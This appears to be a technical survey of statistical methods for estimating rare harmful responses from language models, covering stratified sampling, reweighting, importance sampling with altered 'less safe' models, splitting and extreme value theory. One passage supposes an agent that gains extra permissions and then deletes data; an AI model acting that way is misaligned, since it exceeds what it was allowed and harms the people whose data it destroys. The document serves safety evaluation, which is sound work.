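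Suppose 20% of the small group's responses are harmful and nobody else's are. A million deployment responses then contain about 200 harmful ones, but 82% of tests with 1,000 random responses contain none. The rule of three remains valid, because its bound of 0.3% is well above the true harm rate of 0.02%. It would fail if the tester recruited participants from a panel that the group never joins, because the test would then never include the group's harmful responses, however large it was. Missing a group also makes forecasts less reliable. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, deliberately included a dangerous kind of prompt so rare that a test of 44 prompts usually lacked it, and a forecast based on the test was too low.

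A tester who knows that the group exists needs only 14 responses from its members for a more than 95% chance of finding at least one harmful response. Random sampling from all users needs about 15,000 responses for the same chance.

A measure for the whole population also gives little information about what this group experiences. At α = 1%, the ES of a 0-or-1 harm score is 1 for the group and 0.02 for the population. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023), a framework for choosing system prompts whose risk stays within a limit, therefore also bounds differences in risk between groups, such as male and female users.

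### Random sampling or fixed quotas

Instead of drawing users at random, a tester can fix the number of responses nⱼ from each group. The scores are then independent but not identically distributed. To estimate the mixture's quantile, the tester weights each group's observed share of scores above t by wⱼ, adds these up, and finds the t at which the total falls to α. If pⱼ is the true share of group j above q,

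variance of the quantile estimate ≈ Σ wⱼ² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/nⱼ ÷ f(q)²

as Cannamela, Garnier and Iooss (2008) derive in *Controlled stratification for quantile estimation*. For ES, the variance of group j's excesses over q replaces pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), and α² replaces f(q)².

Proportional quotas, with nⱼ = wⱼN, remove the chance variation in how many responses come from each group. The α(1 − α) term in the variance under random sampling becomes α(1 − α) − Σ wⱼ(pⱼ − α)², which is never larger. The reduction is small in the tail, because most of the variation there comes from which responses within a group happen to be extreme.

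The best quotas take more responses where the outcome is more variable. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) trace this rule, known as Neyman allocation, to a 1934 work in their paper *TS-Neyman*. For the quantile, it sets

nⱼ proportional to wⱼ · √(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ))

If a response from group j costs cⱼ, the right side is divided by √cⱼ. With 10,000 responses from ordinary users and attackers and α = 1%, the standard errors are:

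| Sampling method | Responses from attackers | Standard error of quantile | Standard error of ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 10% | 0.146 | 0.241 |
| Proportional quotas | 10% | 0.144 | 0.238 |
| Best quotas for the quantile | 30% | 0.120 | 0.161 |
| Best quotas for ES | 46% | 0.126 | 0.151 |
| Equal quotas | 50% | 0.129 | 0.151 |

The best quotas reduce the variance of the quantile estimate by a third and that of the ES estimate by 61%. Equal quotas do almost as well here and require no knowledge of the tails.

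The tester has to estimate pⱼ from a pilot sample, which is risky for rare events. A pilot of 100 ordinary users' responses contains no score above q in 67% of cases. The estimated standard deviation is then 0, and the formula assigns ordinary users no further responses, although they account for 36% of the tail. Cannamela and colleagues ran into this problem with strata (the groups for their quotas) formed from the output of a fast approximate model. In one example with 2,000 observations and α = 5%, adaptive quotas over three strata cut the standard deviation of the quantile estimate from 0.33 to 0.12, while a method equivalent to proportional quotas over two strata cut it only to 0.29. At 200 observations, the adaptive method still halved the standard deviation. At 100 it failed, because some pilots assigned a stratum no observations.

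Morikawa and colleagues avoid this by treating each group's variance as uncertain. Before every observation, their algorithm draws a plausible variance for each group and samples the group where one more observation would reduce the error most. A group with few observations sometimes gets a high draw, so the algorithm keeps sampling it. They estimated average losses, not quantiles. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, the method's mean squared error stayed within about 8% of the best possible, while rules that relied directly on small pilots could be more than ten times worse. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a similar result by Cai and Rafi, who showed that a small pilot can make estimated Neyman quotas less efficient than equal ones.

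Another option is to estimate the variability without a pilot. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorted benchmark questions by how inconsistently a smaller model answered them, and used its answers to set quotas. With 70 labelled answers, the squared error of the average score was up to 28% lower than with random sampling. For a rare harm, this works only if the smaller model's behaviour indicates where the larger model's harmful responses occur.

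### Bounds without identical distributions

Some earlier bounds still hold when responses are independent but have different distributions. If response i is harmful with probability pᵢ, the probability that none of N responses is harmful is the product of the terms 1 − pᵢ. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so this product is at most (1 − p̄)^N, where p̄ is the average of the pᵢ. The rule of three therefore holds for the average harm rate over the test. The same argument extends the relative-entropy bound for the quantile, whose factors 1 − s + s·e^(−θ) may also differ between responses.

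With proportional quotas, the average over the test is also the average in deployment. With other quotas, a clean test implies only that

harm rate in deployment ≤ 3 · (largest value of wⱼ/nⱼ)

at 95% confidence. If ordinary users with a weight of 90% supply only 5,000 of 10,000 harmless responses, the bound is 5.4 per 10,000 instead of 3.0. Proportional quotas give the lowest bound, so a tester who expects no harmful responses should allocate them differently from one who wants to estimate the tail.

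### Reweighting to the deployment mix

Often the test already exists and its mix differs from the deployment's. If group j supplies a share vⱼ of the test, the tester can give each of its responses the weight wⱼ/vⱼ. The usual formula for the effective sample size is then

effective sample size = N / Σ (wⱼ²/vⱼ)

This formula assumes that the scores vary equally within each group. The tail can behave very differently, as the example with 10% attackers in deployment shows:

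| Attackers in a test of 10,000 | Effective sample size by the formula | Effective sample size for the 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6,100 | 12,800 |
| 1% | 5,500 | 1,600 |

In the first test, the formula indicates a loss of information, but the extra attackers make the quantile estimate more precise. In the second, the 100 attackers produce about six scores above q, each with a weight of 10, and the formula greatly understates the loss of precision. A tester can avoid these errors by computing the variance from the weighted indicators of exceeding q or, for ES, from the weighted excesses. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) similarly uses the squared weights together with the estimated errors when it reweights model scores to a deployment population.

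Reweighting works only if each group's scores have the same distribution in the test as in deployment. Paid testers who imitate attackers may be less skilled than real ones, and no choice of weights corrects for that. Reweighting also can't account for a group with no responses in the test, because its weight would be infinite.

*Prompt Risk Control* handles cases where the tester has scored test prompts but only unscored prompts from deployment. One of its examples is a hospital that wants to use a model to summarize clinical notes and has reference summaries only from another hospital. The method has five steps:

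1. Train a classifier to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts, and use it to find an interval for the weight of each prompt.
2. Keep each test prompt with probability equal to the midpoint of its interval divided by b, where b is at least as large as every midpoint.
3. Compute an upper bound on the quantiles of the scores that remain.
4. Raise this bound to allow for the uncertainty in the weights.
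5. Derive the bound on the quantile, ES or another measure from it.

If the weights are exact, the remaining prompts are an i.i.d. sample from the deployment distribution, so the earlier confidence intervals apply to them. However, only about N/b prompts remain. The largest weight is 1.8 in the test with 50% attackers, which leaves about 5,600 responses, and 10 in the test with 1% attackers, which leaves only 1,000.

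### Uncertain weights

A company can estimate the weights by classifying a random sample of its users. Bignozzi and colleagues study the error when the groups' distributions are known and only the weights are estimated from n random draws. The large-deviation rate for a reported value is the smallest relative entropy Σ ŵⱼ ln(ŵⱼ/wⱼ) of any weights ŵⱼ that would produce it. One of their examples, an insurer with two groups of drivers whose claims are exponentially distributed, has the same form as the example with ordinary users and attackers.

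For the reported 1% quantile to be so high that only 0.5% of responses exceed it, attackers would have to make up 24% of the sample instead of 10%. The probability of this error decays at a rate of 0.080 per user, about 40 times the rate of 0.00194 when the tester estimates the quantile from the scores alone. The opposite error, reporting a value that 2% of responses exceed, is impossible here because that value would lie below both groups' quantiles.

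In practice, the tester also has to estimate the groups' tails, and the two errors combine. If the weights come from 1,000 classified users, the attackers' weight has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, which contributes an error of 0.083 to the quantile. Combined with the 0.120 from the best quotas, this gives a total standard error of 0.145, practically the same as for random sampling, so the quotas bring no benefit. With 10,000 classified users, the total standard error falls to 0.122.

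Sometimes the tester knows only a range for the weights. For any fixed c, the expression in the minimum formula is linear in the weights, so the worst case lies at an extreme point of the permitted range. Zhu and Fukushima (2009) minimize this kind of worst-case ES for investment portfolios in *Worst-Case Conditional Value-at-Risk with Application to Robust Portfolio Management*. If attackers account for between 5% and 20% of responses, the results are:

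| Weight of attackers | 1% quantile | 1% ES |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.06 | 6.46 |
| 10% | 5.51 | 7.15 |
| 20% | 6.31 | 8.16 |

The range for ES is 1.7 wide, about seven times the standard error from 10,000 random responses, and collecting more responses does not narrow it. *Robust Optimal Portfolio in a Mixture Setting with Partial Ambiguity* (2026) considers a harder case where one group's distribution is also unknown.

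### Weights that drift

The mix can also change after the test, for instance when a jailbreak spreads or a school district adopts the model. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) derives that, for any change in the score distribution, ES changes by at most W/α. Here W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which scores have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the attackers' weight rises from 10% to 12%, 2% of responses move to a group whose mean score is higher by 1, so W is 0.02. At α = 1%, the bound is 2, but ES rises by only 0.24.

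The minimum formula gives a much tighter bound when the groups are known. Leaving c at the old quantile can only overstate the new ES, so a weight shift of δ from ordinary users to attackers raises ES by at most

δ · (attackers' mean excess over q − ordinary users' mean excess over q) / α

where each mean counts scores below q as 0. In the example, this is 0.02 × (0.127 − 0.004)/0.01 = 0.25, almost exactly the true increase. The tester can estimate both means from the original test.

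If the new users belong to a group that was not in the test, the bound must allow for all of them having the worst score. The increase in ES is bounded only if scores have a maximum M. Replacing a share δ of the old traffic then raises ES by at most δ(M − q)/α, where q is the quantile, so one new response in a thousand could raise the 1% ES by a tenth of the distance from q to M.

*C-RAG* (2024) bounds the risk of language models that retrieve documents before answering. It measures drift by the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The bounds increase linearly with this distance and remain informative up to 0.2. In the two-group example, a distance of 0.2 corresponds to an increase in the attackers' weight from 10% to 32%.

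### A gap between the groups' scores

Small errors in the groups' weights can cause large errors in the estimated quantile if the groups' scores do not overlap. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for ordinary users and between 4 and 5 for attackers, and attackers account for exactly 1% of responses. If a test of 10,000 random responses contains more than 100 from attackers, the estimated 1% quantile is at least 4. Otherwise, it is at most 1. A jump like this violates the continuity condition of Bartl and Eckstein.

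Fixed quotas remove the randomness in the number of attackers, but the estimate then depends on the weight the tester assumes for them. A weight of 0.99% gives a quantile of about 1, and a weight of 1.01% gives at least 4. Drift in the attackers' actual weight has the same effect on the true quantile. If that weight rises from 0.9% to 1.1%, the quantile jumps from about 1.0 to 4.1, while ES increases only from 4.15 to 4.55.

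## How can rare harmful events be estimated with fewer samples?

With n independent responses and a harm rate of p, the estimated rate has a relative standard error of about 1/√(np). Reducing this error to 10% takes about 100 harmful responses, which means sampling about 10 million responses if the harm rate is 10⁻⁵. Several methods need far fewer samples because they make harmful responses more common in the test and then correct the estimate for that increase.

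### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws from a proposal distribution Q instead of the original distribution P. Each draw x gets the weight P(x)/Q(x), just as responses from over-represented user groups got a lower weight. Let h(x) be 1 if x is harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

estimate = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

The estimate is correct on average because Q cancels:

Σ Q(x) · h(x) · P(x)/Q(x) = Σ h(x) · P(x) = p

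This requires Q(x) to be above 0 for every harmful response the original model can produce. The variance is

variance of the estimate = (1/n) · [ Σ h(x) · P(x)²/Q(x) − p² ]

The ideal proposal is h(x)P(x)/p, which draws only harmful responses, in the same relative proportions as the original model. Every weight then equals p, so the variance is 0 and a single draw gives p exactly. A tester can't use this proposal directly because it depends on the unknown p, but can try to approximate it.

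Suppose a model responds harmfully to some prompt 10 times in a million. In 8 of those cases it warns the user and then complies, and in 2 it complies at once. Suppose also that a proposal changes the probability of all responses of one kind by the same factor. For a relative standard error of 10%, the tester needs:

| Source of the responses | Warns, then complies | Complies at once | Responses needed |
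|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0008% | 0.0002% | 10 million |
| Balanced proposal | 40% | 10% | 100 |
| Lopsided proposal | 10% | 40% | 550 |
| One-sided proposal | 0.0008% | 50% | 8 million |

The balanced proposal makes both kinds of harm 50,000 times as common, so every harmful response has a weight of 1/50,000. Half of all responses are also harmful under the one-sided proposal, but it saves almost no samples because harmful responses with a warning, which make up most of the harm, are as rare as before.

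Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts that explain these differences. If r is the share of harmful responses under the proposal,

n · (relative standard error)² = (1 − r)/r + χ²/r

The first part shrinks as harm becomes more common. The number χ² measures how far the proposal distorts the proportions among harmful responses. For the lopsided proposal, χ² is 0.8²/0.2 + 0.2²/0.8 − 1 = 2.25. With r = 0.5, the sum is 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, which gives the 550 responses in the table.

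### Searching for inputs that cause failures

In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied a simple version of the problem for language models. Parulekar and Liu (2026) describe the setting in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. The input is random text from a known distribution, and the model always chooses its most likely next token (a word or part of a word). The goal is to estimate how often the model chooses one particular token, when the true probability is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

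Wu and Hilton tried importance sampling over inputs, searching for texts that trigger the target token. For the rarest tokens, the search often found no such text, so the estimate was 0. Another of their methods splits the model's internal state into two parts and recombines those from n inputs into n² artificial states. This method avoids estimates of 0 but treats the two parts as independent, and Parulekar and Liu found that it mostly overestimates rare events.

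A tester can also learn the proposal from the failures themselves. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, did this with the cross-entropy method, on mathematics problems made from templates. Each template has slots for names and numbers, and the original distribution P picks all combinations with equal probability. The method works as follows:

1. Start with a proposal Q equal to P.
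2. Draw a batch of problems from Q, run the model and keep the failures, each with weight P/Q.
3. For every slot, calculate each value's weighted share of the failures.
4. Move Q a tenth of the way towards these shares.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, ten times in all, then estimate the failure rate by importance sampling from the final Q.

The cross-entropy method is named after the quantity that step 3 minimizes, the cross-entropy between the ideal proposal and Q. Suppose a slot has 20 possible values and one of them accounts for 80% of the failures. That value's probability under Q rises from 5% to about 12.5% after one round and 54% after ten.

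The savings in this example are smaller than one would expect from the concentration of failures. If the other 20% of failures are spread evenly over the remaining values, the final Q draws those values less often than P does, so each failure there has a weight of about 2. The method then needs about half as many responses as plain sampling. Large savings require nearly all failures to follow some pattern that Q can represent.

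Kim and colleagues found that, for three pairs of model and template, a single value accounted for 81% to 86% of failures. The model gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, mostly failed on one template when 2/7 of the golf balls were blue, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly miscalculated 35 × 43.

On the template with that multiplication, importance sampling needed 156 times fewer model calls than plain sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval, even counting the calls used to learn Q. For all other pairs, the savings ranged from none to a factor of about 17. The method saved almost nothing where Gemini failed 2.6% of the time and its errors were diffuse.

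In these tests, a failure was a wrong majority vote over several answers to the same problem. Voting removes random slips and leaves the systematic errors, which are easier to learn. The template with the 156-fold saving in samples used 16 answers per vote. The saving fell to about 3-fold with 8 answers, and there was almost none with 4. A harmful response to a single user involves no vote, and Kim and colleagues expect their method to be less effective there.

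The method also needs some failures to start from, because Q stays the same if a batch contains none. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, a batch of 100,000 contains only one failure on average. Graded harm scores can help, because the tester can first look for inputs that score above a low threshold and then raise the threshold in steps.

### Mixing in the original distribution

After learning Q, Kim and colleagues replace it with a mixture that draws from P with probability λ:

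mixture = (1 − λ) · Q + λ · P

The mixture gives every response at least λ times its original probability, so no weight can exceed 1/λ. The variance is then at most p/(λn). With λ = 0.1, sampling with even a useless Q takes at most about ten times as many responses as plain sampling. Without the mixture, there is no limit on how many responses a poor Q could require. When Q is good, the mixture loses little efficiency, because only a tenth of the draws come from P, and almost all of those are harmless.

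### Altered models as proposals

Harm can also depend on chance in the response rather than on the input. To measure this for a fixed prompt, Angell and colleagues draw responses from an altered version of the model that produces harmful ones more often. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its weight is a product too:

weight = product over all tokens of P(token | text so far) / Q(token | text so far)

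Small differences between the models add up over a long response. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, and their sum is roughly normal. After 200 tokens, the variation in the weights multiplies the number of responses needed by e² ≈ 7. After 1,000 tokens, the factor is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000. Long agent runs are therefore much harder to reweight than short answers.

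Angell and colleagues keep the models close by mixing the original model's token probabilities into the proposal at every token. The proposal can then produce every response the original can, but the weight of a response is not capped at 1/λ, because each token's ratio is capped separately and the weight of a 100-token response is the product of 100 such ratios. They choose the strength of the alteration and of the mixing by applying the cross-entropy criterion to a tenth of the requests in the test set.

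Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than plain sampling to produce matching estimates. They report that 500 responses are enough to estimate probabilities of a harmful response around 10⁻⁴. With plain sampling, 500 responses to a prompt with that probability would include a harmful one only about 5% of the time. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in answers to harmless questions, and it reduced the number of responses needed the most where these were rare.

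The comparison is weakest for the rarest harms. The reference values came from 10,000 plain responses per prompt, which contain only one harmful response on average if the probability is 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues left out prompts with no harmful response in the reference sample, so the remaining reference values were at least 10⁻⁴, even if the true probability was lower. They acknowledge that the reference values are less reliable in this range.

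Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events, though not harmful behaviours, for which they had reliable reference probabilities. They also use an altered model as the proposal but do not need examples of the event to construct it. For events involving the presence of particular tokens, with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation used to train the proposal. The estimates were still imprecise. With 128 responses per estimate, 95% of estimates for such events on the small model GPT-2 were within a factor of about 16 of the truth.

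In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) sample rare texts without building another model. They give each text a probability proportional to P(x)·e^(−λφ(x)), where φ is a score such as readability and λ here sets how strongly the sampling favours extreme scores. To draw from this distribution, they repeatedly cut a text at some point, let the original model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a fixed rule. Successive texts share a beginning, so they form a dependent sequence. Dorman and colleagues run several such sequences with different values of λ and combine them by importance sampling.

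*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* applies this method to a small model that writes children's stories. According to its summary, 8 million generations were enough to study texts with an estimated probability of one in a hundred trillion. That probability is too small to check by plain sampling. When Yang and colleagues ran the method on events with known probabilities, it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

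### Splitting promising responses

Splitting methods write a small probability as a product of larger ones. If a score measures progress towards the harm, the tester can set rising thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on, and estimate

P(harm) = P(score ≥ L₁) · P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) · …

If six thresholds each keep a tenth of the cases, the product of those fractions is one in a million. If the samples at each threshold were independent, each fraction would add 9/n to the squared relative error, where n is the number of samples per threshold. For a total relative error of 10%, the tester would need 5,400 samples per threshold, or 32,400 in total, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. The actual reduction is smaller because the samples at each threshold are generated from those that passed the previous one, so they are not independent.

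Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the internal states of small language models. Their method often had the lowest error when they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalized underestimates much more, Wu and Hilton's recombination method could do better, because it tends to overestimate. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) replace splitting's hand-made score with one learned from the model's internal representations.

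Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, split responses while the model is still writing them:

1. Start N responses, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the original model extend each one to the next checkpoint.
3. Sort the partial responses into groups by a signal of how likely they are to end in harm.
4. Give every group about the same number of places. Fill the places by drawing from the group's partial responses in proportion to their weights, and divide the group's total weight equally among the copies.
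5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the responses are complete, then add up the weights of the harmful ones.

Suppose 95 of 100 partial responses begin with a refusal and 5 begin to comply. After step 4, there are 50 of each. Each refusal has a weight of 0.019, and each response that begins to comply has a weight of 0.001. The total weight of each group stays the same, so the estimate is correct on average, whatever signal the tester uses.

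The variance depends on how well the signal predicts harm. If 1% of the responses that begin to comply end in harm and none of the refusals do, the variance in a large sample is about a ninth of that of plain sampling. If the signal splits the responses into the same 95% and 5% but is unrelated to harm, the variance is 1.8 times that of plain sampling, because half of the responses carry most of the weight.

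Liu and colleagues tested this on toxic endings to a children's story, which had a probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. They ran each method 40 times with 14,336 samples per run. With that many samples, an estimate from plain sampling would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵.

| Method | Standard deviation | Variance saving over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting, best signal | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 |
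| Splitting, toxicity score of the unfinished text | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.4 |
| Splitting, random groups | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 |

A value below 1 means the method did worse than plain sampling. Liu and colleagues give the savings for splitting, and the 0.6 follows from the same formula. That is far below the 10- to 20-fold saving that Angell and colleagues found on their own tasks, so a gain on one task may not carry over to another. The best signal combined the model's internal representations early in the text with the toxicity score later. Even with this signal, the standard deviation was larger than the probability. The main improvement was that only about 3% of runs returned 0, compared with about 84% for plain sampling.

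On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, splitting made estimates less variable only for the rarest harm. For requests about illegal goods, with a harm rate of 0.25%, the estimates from 1,024 samples varied less than half as much as plain sampling estimates would. For disinformation and harassment, with harm rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, they varied at least as much as plain sampling estimates would. Each figure comes from only five runs.

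### When the proposal misses a way of failing

In the example with warnings, the one-sided proposal makes immediate compliance common but leaves compliance after a warning as rare as before. An altered model could easily behave this way if the alteration removes the habit of warning users. If the tester draws 1,000 responses from this proposal, there is a 99.2% chance that none contains a warning followed by compliance. In that case, about 500 responses comply immediately, and the estimate is 2.0 harms per million, with a 95% interval from about 1.9 to 2.1, although the true rate is 10 per million.

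Such a response appears in the other 0.8% of tests. Because it has a weight of 1, it alone adds 1,000 per million to the estimate, making the estimate about 100 times too high. The average over all tests is exactly right, but almost every test gives a number that is five times too low and looks very precise.

The usual checks do not reveal the problem. Testers often compute an effective sample size from the weights, which drops when a few responses dominate. Here all the observed harmful responses have the same weight, so the check gives the best possible result. Yang and colleagues stress that observed weights cannot prove that the proposal covers unseen failures. They illustrate this with a small simulation in which most samples from a concentrated proposal severely underestimated χ².

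Proposals designed for one definition of harm can produce estimates that are far too low under a wider definition. Liu and colleagues drew samples with proposals designed for very toxic stories, then reused those samples with a lower toxicity threshold, which includes many stories that the proposals rarely produce. At the lowest threshold, the true rate was about 29 per 100,000. Angell and colleagues' method and another proposal-based method gave estimates that were 58% and 61% too low. The splitting estimates were within 15% of the true rate, because splitting draws from the original model whatever the definition of harm.

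Splitting can still miss a kind of harmful response, because it can only copy partial responses that the original model has already begun. If that kind starts with an opening that occurs once in a million responses, a run with 14,000 samples will probably not contain that opening.

Mixing in the original distribution caps the weights but rarely uncovers a missed failure. With λ = 0.1 and 10,000 draws, about 1,000 come from the original model. If none of these contains a new kind of harm, the rule of three only limits the rate of missed harm to 0.3%, which is 300 times the harm rate in the example. To rule out missed harm at a rate as low as the estimate, the tester would need about as many responses as for plain sampling.

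A broad proposal gives better protection. Yang and colleagues recommend steering it towards a condition that every failure must meet, even if many harmless responses meet it too. For an agent that might gain extra permissions and then delete data, the condition could be issuing a delete command. Harmless cases only waste samples, whereas a condition that excludes some failures can make the estimate too low. A tester can also draw from several proposals that produce the harm in different ways and use their mixture as Q in the weights.

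Extremely small estimates are therefore hard to interpret. For one request, Angell and colleagues report a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² for the model Phi-4, estimated from about 1,000 draws. The model may be that safe on this request, or the proposal may almost never produce the model's usual way of failing.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

A tester can also use a less safe model without calculating importance weights. The tester builds intermediate models between the less safe model and the original, measures the harm rate where harm is common enough to observe, and extrapolates to the original. If the rate is 10% at 40% of the way from the less safe model to the original, 1% at 60% and 0.1% at 80%, a straight line through the logarithms gives 0.01% for the original. A few thousand responses per intermediate model are enough, and the method also works for long agent runs, whose weights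 would vary too much for importance sampling.

However, the line may not stay straight. If it doesn't, drawing more responses won't correct the error, whereas importance sampling eventually gives the right answer if the tester draws enough responses.

The two models may also fail in different ways. Suppose again that the original model complies at once 2 times in a million and complies after a warning 8 times in a million. The less safe model complies at once half the time, and this rate falls along a straight line on the logarithmic scale between the two models, reaching 0.1% halfway. If every model along the way complies after a warning 8 times in a million, these responses make up less than 1% of the harm at the halfway point, and the tester would hardly notice them. Extending the line to the original model then gives an estimate of 2 per million, the same as the one-sided proposal usually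 gives, when the true rate is 10 per million.

### Quantiles and Expected Shortfall from weighted samples

Weighted samples can also give the tail quantile and ES of a graded harm score. Nyquist replaces the observed share of scores above t with a weighted share:

weighted share above t = (1/n) · (sum of the weights of all responses scoring above t)

To apply the usual definitions of the quantile and ES to this share, the tester sorts the responses by score and adds up the weights from the top until they reach αn. The quantile is the score at that point. The ES is the weighted average of the scores from the top down to it, counting only as much of the last response's weight as is needed to reach αn.

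With 1,000 draws and α = 1%, the weights in the tail must add up to 10. In plain sampling, every weight is 1, so the tail contains 10 responses. If the proposal gives high-scoring responses a weight of 0.05, the tail contains 200 responses.

The variance formulas from plain sampling still apply, with each exceedance or excess multiplied by its weight:

variance of the quantile estimate ≈ Var(w · 1{X > q}) / (n f(q)²)

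variance of the ES estimate ≈ Var(w · (X − q)⁺) / (α² n)

Here w is the weight of the response, 1{X > q} is 1 if its score exceeds q and 0 otherwise, the variances are those under the proposal, and f is the original density. For exponential scores with mean 1, suppose the proposal is an exponential distribution with mean 5. About 40% of draws then exceed the 1% quantile. With 10,000 draws, the standard errors are:

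| | Plain sampling | Importance sampling | Saving in draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile (true value 4.605) | 0.0995 | 0.024 | 17 times |
| ES (true value 5.605) | 0.141 | 0.018 | 60 times |

ES benefits more because most of its error comes from very high scores, and the proposal produces many of them. For the same reason, a proposal with too thin a tail can make the ES estimate unreliable. Nyquist's theorem requires, among other conditions, that the average of X²w under the original distribution be finite. An exponential proposal with a mean of 0.5 or less violates this condition and gives the ES estimate infinite variance.

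A missed failure also affects ES more than the quantile. Suppose 0.1% of responses score 100 and the rest follow the exponential distribution. The true 1% quantile is 4.71 and the true ES is 15.1. If the proposal never produces the responses that score 100, the quantile estimate is still about 4.60, but the ES estimate is only about 5.6.

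## Can the tail be predicted beyond the size of the test?

Importance sampling and splitting require the tester to produce rare failures during the test. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that producing many severe failures on purpose can itself be dangerous. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's simulations with deployment-like prompts lose resolution once a behaviour is rare enough. A tester can instead find a pattern in the highest scores of an ordinary test and extrapolate it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

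### Why extrapolation needs an assumption

Suppose two models have the same exponential distribution of harm scores, except that one response in a million from the second model scores 1,000. A test of 10,000 responses from the second model contains no such response 99% of the time, and it then can't be distinguished from a test of the first model. The average score in the worst millionth is 14.8 for the first model and 1,000 for the second, so any estimate from such a test is badly wrong for at least one of them.

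Order statistics do not help either, because the largest of 10,000 scores has only a 1% chance of exceeding the one-in-a-million quantile. For the largest score to be a 95% upper bound on that quantile, the tester needs about three million responses. With fewer, the tester has to assume something about the shape of the tail beyond the data.

### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory limits the possible shapes of the distribution of the largest score in a large sample. The largest of N scores drawn independently from the same distribution can be rescaled by subtracting one number and dividing by another, both of which depend on N. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the distribution of the rescaled maximum approaches a limit as N grows, and the limit is not a single point, then the limit belongs to one of three types.

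| Type | Tail of the scores | Shape ξ | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | falls faster than any power | 0 | exponential, normal, lognormal |
| Fréchet | falls like a power s^(−a) | 1/a | Pareto |
| Reverse Weibull | ends at a maximum | negative | uniform |

Under suitable mixing conditions, dependent sequences have the same types of limit distribution, with N multiplied by the extremal index. Scores of 0 or 1 have no such limit, so the theory applies only to graded scores.

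The theory also describes the scores above a high threshold u. Under the same conditions, the excess over u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution with a scale β and a shape ξ:

P(X − u > x | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ)

For ξ = 0 the right side becomes e^(−x/β). The tester estimates β and ξ from the scores above u. If ζ is the share of scores above u, the quantile for a much smaller tail fraction α is

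q = u + (β/ξ) · ((ζ/α)^ξ − 1), or u + β ln(ζ/α) for ξ = 0

If ξ is below 1, the same fit gives an Expected Shortfall of (q + β − ξu)/(1 − ξ).

The error of such a quantile grows with the distance from the data. Let L = ln(ζ/α) be that distance on a logarithmic scale, and let k be the number of scores above u. A tester who knows that ξ = 0 only has to estimate β, and the standard error is about β√((1 + L²)/k). A tester who also has to estimate ξ by maximum likelihood gets, when the true ξ is 0,

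standard error ≈ β · √((1 + 2L² − L³ + L⁴/4)/k)

which eventually grows like L² instead of L. For 10,000 exponential scores with mean 1 and a threshold that 100 of them exceed, the standard errors are:

| Tail fraction | True quantile | Standard error, ξ known | Standard error, ξ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 0.93 | 3.4 |
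| 1 in 100 million | 18.4 | 1.4 | 8.3 |

The estimate of ξ has a standard error of 0.1 here, so the data hardly distinguish ξ = −0.1 from ξ = 0.1. With the same threshold and scale, those two values give one-in-a-million quantiles of 10.6 and 19.7. All these figures assume that the scores above u exactly follow a generalized Pareto distribution.

### A line through the ten most dangerous prompts

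Jones and colleagues apply this idea to language models. They use the elicitation probability as a graded score, because a prompt that never produced harm in the test can still have come closer to it than other prompts. Their method forecasts the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds:

1. Draw m test prompts from the same distribution as the deployment prompts, and determine each prompt's elicitation probability p.
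2. Convert each probability to the score ψ = −ln(−ln p).
3. Sort the scores, and assign to the i-th highest the tail share S = i/(m + 1).
4. Fit the line ln S = aψ + b to the ten highest scores by least squares. The slope a is negative.
5. Set S = 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
6. Convert this score back to a probability, p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

(The paper prints ln n − b in step 5, but solving the line's equation gives ln n + b.)

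The line is equivalent to assuming a generalized Pareto tail for ψ with ξ = 0 and scale −1/a. Fixing the shape in advance avoids most of the growth in error in the last column above, but only if the assumption is right. Although ψ has no upper limit, p(n) always stays between 0 and 1, and −ln p(n) falls as n^(1/a).

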